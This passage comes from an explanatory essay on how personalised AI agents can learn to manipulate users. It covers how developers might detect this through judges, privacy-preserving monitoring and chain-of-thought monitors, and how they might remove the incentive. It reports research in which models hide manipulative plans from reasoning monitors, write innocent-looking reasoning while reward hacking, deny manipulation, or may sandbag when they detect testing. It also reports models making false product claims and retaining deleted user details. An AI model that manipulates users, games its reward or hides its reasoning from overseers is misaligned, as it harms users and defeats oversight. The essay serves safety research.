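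When harm is rare, a judge can also flag more harmless replies than harmful ones. Suppose it reads 10,000 replies, of which 1.8% are harmful. If it catches 94% of the harmful ones, as the DeepMind judge did on the clear examples, it will find about 169 of the 180. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless replies, it will add 491 false alarms, and only about a quarter of the flagged replies will be harmful. Someone would have to read all 660, or at least check whether they cluster around a particular kind of user.

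### Monitoring conversations while protecting privacy

Simulated tests can include only the kinds of people their designers thought of, whereas a product's real conversations include everyone who uses it. Sharma and colleagues searched real Claude conversations, but they examined each one separately, and none of the coach's messages to Ruth would look harmful on its own.

Detecting what happened to her would require linking her conversations over many months. That would create a detailed record of how one person responds to influence, which is what a manipulative company would want. One compromise would be to link the conversations on the user's own device or inside a restricted system, and release only totals for groups of users.

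Totals can miss harm to a small targeted group, because protecting privacy usually means hiding results for small groups. If a company reported nothing about groups of fewer than 1,000 people, harm to 0.1% of users could not appear in its figures until it had a million users. Monitoring also can't easily establish causes. The coach may send a lonely person more emotional messages because it has learned to exploit loneliness, or because that person talks about their feelings more.

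### Can a model's written reasoning reveal a plan?

Many models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. An AI coach might write that a user came back the last time it sounded hurt, so it should sound hurt again. A monitor, usually another model, could read the reasoning and block the message. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" for how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended from evidence such as its actions and outputs.

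*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that researchers must test separately whether a model's reasoning accurately describes how it reached its answer and whether that reasoning is useful to a monitor, because reasoning can have either property without the other. It also proposes that anyone who claims to oversee a model by reading its reasoning should state which property they tested, how much of the reasoning they could see, and how the evidence supports the claim.

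Manipulation can be hard to detect from a model's reasoning. The models trained by Williams and Carroll usually presented harmful advice in their reasoning as good for the user. Questioning them afterwards did not work much better. When asked to justify a harmful reply, they tended to describe it as harmless. When Williams and Carroll confronted a model about treating some users differently, it usually either refused to continue or admitted to tailoring its replies. Such an admission is worth investigating, but a denial would be weak evidence that the model was not manipulating users.

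Evidence from 2026 suggests that written reasoning is becoming less dependable. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what their reasoning revealed, which made it harder for them to hide a plan. But in November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that better initial training and some design changes help models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give them more control over what they write. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. In December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported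 that the institute's own pre-release tests suggested the same trend.

A model's written reasoning can mislead even when the model isn't hiding anything. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models often reached correct answers to school mathematics problems through invalid written steps, especially on harder problems. No monitor was present, and nothing in the experiment rewarded concealment. An AI coach's explanation of why it chose a warm tone deserves even less trust, because it is harder to check than a mathematical step.

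Developers can make the problem worse by training a model not to write down bad intentions. As *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* recounts, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that models penalised for bad reasoning during reinforcement learning still exploited flaws in their reward but wrote harmless-looking reasoning. A company that penalised its coach for writing about guilt could similarly end up with one that used guilt without mentioning it.

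A manipulative plan in the reasoning is therefore good cause for alarm, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the agent isn't manipulating the user. Some learned habits may involve no plan. If training had made the coach slightly warmer about solo workouts, its reasoning might contain only a sincere-looking wish to encourage Ruth.

### What developers report

Developers usually publish a model card or system card with each major release, describing the model and its tests. Some also publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers they test for and how they will respond. Google first published results on manipulation in November 2025, in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro and an accompanying safety framework report. The March 2026 study explained the methods behind those results and added the propensity results and detailed comparisons between countries and domains. Akbulut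 and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also discussed manipulation or related subjects in public documents, but that the field still lacks agreed standards for testing manipulation.

Google's published tests improve substantially on counting how often a model refuses a manipulative request. But they cover a fixed model in a single conversation, and Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised techniques, vulnerable groups and companionship to future work. A product could pass such tests at release and become manipulative after storing notes for six months or going through several rounds of training on users' reactions.

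Tests for manipulation could borrow checks from reports on other dangers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers two in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: testing by outside organisations, and whether the model recognised that it was being evaluated and deliberately underperformed. The second check matters for manipulation too, because a model that could tell simulated users from real ones might treat the simulated ones better.

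For an agent that adapts, a reader would also need to know whether users' reactions were part of the reward, how much memory the agent had during testing, and which earlier version the developer compared it with. The most useful addition would be separate results for different kinds of user, because people outside the company who see only an average can't tell whether a coach occasionally gives anyone a bad reply or gives nearly all its bad replies to the same 2% of people.

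## Can the incentive to manipulate be removed?

Developers can weaken the incentive to manipulate, but the proposals that come closest to removing it also stop an agent from influencing people in ways they would welcome. The best-tested remedies deal with narrower problems, such as sycophancy and misleading advice. Evidence on how to keep agents from changing what people want comes mostly from theory and simulated users.

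| Where it acts | Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Score the agent by the preferences users would have had without it | Worked examples, a simulated recommender |
| Objective | Forbid any effect on users' preferences | Worked examples |
| Objective | Require every version of the user to prefer the agent to inaction | Worked examples |
| Measured shifts | Predict preference shifts and penalise unfamiliar ones | Simulated users |
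| Feedback | Collect ratings after the consequences are known | Experiment with 200 people |
| Feedback | Give users' reactions less weight | Trial with users of Meta's chatbot |
| Feedback | Train against measured sycophancy | Benchmarks, simulated conversations |
| Feedback | Train on written principles | Indirect, from small models |
| Product | Let users see and delete memories | Audit of five commercial agents |
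| Product | Disclose the agent's goals | Indirect, from persuasion experiments |
| Product | Keep the user's profile away from sales targets | Indirect, from simulated users |

### Scoring by the preferences a user would have had

An agent scored by its user's current or final preferences can gain by changing them, and one scored by their initial preferences can gain by keeping them fixed. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues consider using the preferences that the user would have had at each step if the agent had done nothing. The agent then maximises the expected value of

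Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ).

The agent's actions still affect what happens, but they no longer affect who does the scoring.

This solves part of Bob's problem. If he is already a conspiracy theorist and would return to his ordinary self after one step without the system, the best policy is to show him one last piece of conspiracy content, which he would welcome, and then stop, so he doesn't remain a conspiracy theorist.

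This objective doesn't help Derek, the would-be poet. He would go on dreaming of poetry without an assistant, so the objective still favours pushing him into a life he hates. It also gives an agent no credit for improving on what would have happened without it. If a smoker would never have wanted to quit on his own and an assistant changes his mind, the assistant's score still depends on his original preference to keep smoking.

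### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents a training method based on a similar idea. The developer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are one example. Training then ignores any reward that comes from the agent's effect on the delicate part.

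In the fitness coach's case, a is the farewell message, Z is the user's feelings and U is the reward. Ordinary training scores a message by U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is how the user feels after reading it. Path-specific training uses U(a, Z_ā), where Z_ā is how the user would have felt after a default message ā, such as a plain goodbye.

Suppose 22% of users return after a kind farewell and 30% return after a guilt trip, but only 20% would return after the guilt trip if it didn't make them feel guilty. Ordinary training favours the guilt trip because more users return after it. Path-specific training excludes the effect of guilt, so it compares 20% with 22% and favours the kind farewell.

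The agent can still respond to changes that have already happened. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. The path-specific agent takes the short path only if the person has already fallen in, and otherwise takes the long one. A coach trained like this could comfort a user who already felt guilty, but would gain nothing by causing the guilt.

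Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They marked readers' interests as delicate but left the recommender free to increase readers' loyalty. Readers' interests changed more slowly than under the usual training, and the recommender's accuracy barely fell. The interests still changed because the simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations shifted them somewhat.

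Removing the incentive therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. It's unclear whether friendships and tastes are stable. If praising Ruth's solo sessions also improved her training, the coach would have a legitimate reason to keep praising them, and her interest in the club might fade as a side effect.

The developer also has to choose what to mark as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues assume that a news site may build loyalty by giving good service, but a companion app's guilt trips work partly by exploiting loyalty.

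The scores are also hard to calculate, because they depend on a situation that never occurs. In the coach's case, a user would have to read the guilt trip while feeling as they would have after a plain goodbye. Farquhar and colleagues show that, in their general model, experiments alone can't reveal these path-specific effects beyond a single step. A developer would need a simulation of the user or further assumptions about how people respond.

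### Forbidding influence, or requiring every version of the user to agree

A stricter rule lets the agent maximise the user's current satisfaction, but only with policies under which the user's preferences evolve exactly as they would have without the agent. This rules out influence by definition. It also rules out much ordinary help, because Carroll and colleagues count beliefs as part of the cognitive state that must not be affected. A coach that persuaded Omar to rest his sore knee would break the rule if his new belief changed how he rated its advice. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this rule is to do nothing.

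Their other proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence that everyone concerned would accept. "Everyone" here means every version of the user that the system could bring about. A policy π is "unambiguously desirable" (the UD in the name) if, for every reachable cognitive state θ,

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction),

where EU_θ is the expected total score given by a user who stays in state θ throughout. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy would be better for one version of the user without being worse for another.

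Diana's case shows how little this may permit. She is sometimes too tired to want exercise reminders. The table uses the same scores as Bob's example and adds a third action, sending her the gym's opening hours.

| Action | Tired Diana's score | Energised Diana's score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Nudge her to exercise | −100 | 100 |
| Send opening hours | 12 | −95 |

If the trainer can only nudge or do nothing, it must do nothing, even though energised Diana would gain 200 points from a nudge. Each nudge leaves tired Diana 110 points worse off than inaction, so she would reject any policy with even a small chance of nudging her. The rule that protects Bob from conspiracy content also prevents a reminder that Diana might later be grateful for.

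Sending the opening hours passes, because both versions of Diana slightly prefer it to silence. But the rule compares totals. Over 56 days, the trainer could send the opening hours 55 times, earning an extra 55 × 2 = 110 points from tired Diana, and then nudge her once. She would end up exactly as well off as under inaction, so the policy would pass. An agent that is mildly useful most of the time could use the surplus to offset influence that one version of its user would object to.

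Real people could change in far more than two ways, and if even one version of a person they could become disliked the agent, that version could veto it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, designers should reconsider whether to build the system at all. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. They also suggest letting people directly score changes in their own preferences, which the researchers' model doesn't allow. Bob could then object to becoming a conspiracy theorist, as well as to the content.

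### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

A developer can also try to predict a system's effects on people before release. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of what users saw and chose to infer how their preferences change. They then use the model to simulate how the same users' preferences would change with a new recommender.

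The next step is to decide which changes are acceptable. Since nobody can list every good change, the researchers define a few "safe" ones and treat large departures from them as suspect. One safe option is for preferences to stay as they were at the start. Another is for them to change as they would under a recommender that shows random items, as a rough substitute for having no recommender. At each step, the new recommender maximises

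r(uₜ) + r(u₀) + r(uₜ^random),

where r(u) is the value of the user's chosen item according to preferences u. The three terms use the user's current preferences, their initial ones, and those they would have had with random recommendations. A recommender that turns someone into an enthusiast for celebrity gossip scores well on the first term but badly on the other two.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could observe. The table gives average totals for recommenders trained by reinforcement learning.

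| Preferences used to value the items | Ordinary training | Penalised training |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| With random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Combined | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Satisfying current preferences corresponds to engagement here, so the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. Few companies would voluntarily give up that much engagement. The rise in the combined score is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommender was optimised for that score.

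A more informative result is that the method still worked when the researchers trained the recommender on their learned model of users, with a true combined score of 15.52. However, the learned model overestimated the score of the recommender trained without a penalty, putting it at 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly, so a developer could use one like it to choose between two versions, but shouldn't rely on it to show that either is safe.

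The test was also favourable to the method. The researchers built a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and assumed they knew roughly how preferences lead to choices. With real people, the penalty would also discourage welcome changes that weren't on the safe list, such as a new love of opera. For a fitness coach, it isn't obvious what a random baseline would be, since a coach that sends random workouts may still change its users.

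### Feedback after the consequences

Companies usually ask people to rate a reply as soon as they have read it, before they can know whether the advice was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *RLHS* how this can teach a model to raise false hopes. They trained small language models to advise simulated customers, who had to ask the model about each product's features. Training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied but led them to make worse purchases. In one case, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the model said that two of the options had it, though neither did.

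The researchers' alternative is hindsight simulation. After the customer decides, a language model simulates the outcome, such as the customer discovering that the new television lacks 8K, and the customer then rates the chatbot with this knowledge. As long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, the chatbot can't improve its rating by making the customer too optimistic.

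The researchers then tested the trained models on 200 people, who shopped for products with a given requirement in mind and learned afterwards whether their purchase met it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

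A company that looked only at the first row would see no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

This is good evidence that delayed feedback can reduce misleading advice, but the experiment didn't test changes in what people want. Participants had a fixed requirement that the television either met or didn't. A delayed rating wouldn't protect someone like Ruth, whose standards changed along with her habits. Hindsight helps most when the outcome is independent of the user's opinion, such as whether a booking exists or an injury has healed.

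### How much should users' reactions count?

Developers can also keep collecting instant reactions but give them less weight in training. In the Meta trial described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a lower weight made the needless goodbyes rarer but didn't eliminate them.

The protection a low weight gives depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose a gameable user rates harmful encouragement at 8 and good advice at 3. With a weight of 0.1, the harmful reply gains 0.1 × (8 − 3) = 0.5 points over the good advice. Training will still favour it unless the other parts of the reward penalise it by more than that. A safety model that detects the harm can easily do so. But one that misses subtle steering, as Williams and Carroll's judge did, may not penalise it at all, and then even a tiny weight leaves an incentive to give the harmful reply.

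Meta's developers suggest replacing the weighted sum with a constraint, so that predicted hearts count only when a reply is already very helpful. They left this for future work, but expect it to allow a goodbye at the natural end of a conversation and not in reply to gibberish. The constraint would prevent a model from using charm to make up for unhelpful replies, but the model could still end a helpful workout plan with a guilt trip.

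### Training against sycophancy and on written principles

Some unwanted behaviors are easy enough to measure that a developer can train directly against them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each on a small open model for about half an hour, and built on the methods that scored best. They worked on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy.

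In the sycophancy runs, the target model had about two billion weights and tended to give in to users' mistaken beliefs. Almost all of the agents' methods trained it on its own better answers. For example, a method might record the model's answer to a neutral question, then train it to give the same answer when the user pushes for a different one.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents hadn't seen and on larger models. They also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. But plenty of sycophancy remained. In follow-up runs, the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. The methods may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell in all ten cases, though each drop was small enough to be due to chance.

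These results are encouraging for any failure that a benchmark can measure. The sycophancy tests measured whether a model abandons the truth under pressure, not whether a coach slowly changes what someone wants. Chen and colleagues point out that automated researchers have nothing to improve when a failure has no benchmark, and that progress will be slower on failures that take days to appear. They also didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further reinforcement learning, so a company that fixed sycophancy and then resumed training on thumbs-up ratings might bring it back.

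Training on written principles reduces the role of users' approval. In Constitutional AI, a method introduced in 2022, a language model critiques and revises replies using a list of principles. Its judgements then train the reward model, as Liang and colleagues describe. Flattering a user raises the reward only if the language model also rates flattering replies more highly.

Principles seem to protect less against manipulation when another part of the reward conflicts with them. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, small models reinterpreted written principles to fit whatever behavior training had rewarded. But those models received the principles as instructions, after training had already reinforced conflicting behavior, so the result doesn't show what happens when principles shape the reward from the start.

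### Memory that users can see and delete

Changing the training requires a developer's cooperation, but users can apply some remedies themselves. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) describes the usual options. People can switch memory off, read and delete saved memories, or start a temporary chat that neither uses old memories nor creates new ones.

Users seldom decide what goes into memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT had created 96% of its memory entries without a detectable request from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 95%, for 7,051 memory updates. It is therefore important that users can review the entries afterwards, which works only if the list is complete and deleting an entry actually removes it.

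In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested both conditions on five commercial agents. They invented two people with 83 personal details each, such as an illness or a family quarrel, and mentioned these details to the agents in ordinary conversation. They compared the details listed in each agent's visible memory with those the agent revealed under direct questioning. Then they deleted everything and asked again.

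| Agent | Extra details revealed by questions, as a share of all 83 | Answers revealing a detail after full deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31.3% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 34.9% | 23.8% |
| Replika | 9.6% | 13.4% |
| Gemini | 30.1% | 0% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.6% |

The comparison between agents is rough because it used only two invented people. Some answers may also have been lucky guesses, though the researchers chose unusual details to make this less likely. Reliable deletion still seems technically possible, given the low figures for Claude and Gemini, although Gemini revealed a few details after deletion when the researchers asked indirectly.

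*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) shows that information from a deleted message can survive in the chatbot's later replies. If Omar deleted his remark about knee pain but kept the rest of the chat, the coach could still work out his theory from the replies in which it tried to correct him.

The audit looked for facts about the user, but a record of what influences them would matter more for manipulation. An AI coach might let Ruth correct her shoe size while storing a hidden prediction that she will come back if the coach sounds hurt. To limit manipulation, memory controls would have to cover such predictions too.

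### Disclosing goals and separating them from the user's profile

An agent could also tell people what it is trying to achieve. For example, the coach could tell users that its maker earns more when they renew. This might not stop the influence from working, since Velez and colleagues' openly persuasive chatbot was far more effective than their covert one. But much of the open chatbot's effect may have come from good arguments, which disclosure isn't supposed to block. Disclosure also lets people decline the conversation or discount advice that suits the seller.

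A more structural remedy is to keep what an agent knows about a user separate from the company's sales and engagement targets. One component could use Ruth's calendar, injuries and goals to plan her training, while another handled renewals and sent every customer the same offer. Gârbacea wants outside auditors to examine personalised systems for manipulation, and testers to deliberately try to push those systems into harmful adaptations. Such tests could check whether the two components stay separate.

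Stored personal details may well leak. When Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails on a user's behalf, 31.9% of its responses gave the outside recipient a stored personal detail that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. An agent also doesn't need a stored profile to find people's weaknesses. Williams and Carroll's model learned to identify gameable users from their replies alone, so a renewals component that chats with customers could learn their weaknesses the same way.

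The separation would have to extend to training too. If the company retrained the planning component on renewals, it would again reward the coach for using its information about Ruth to keep her subscribed, even if everyone received the same renewal offers.
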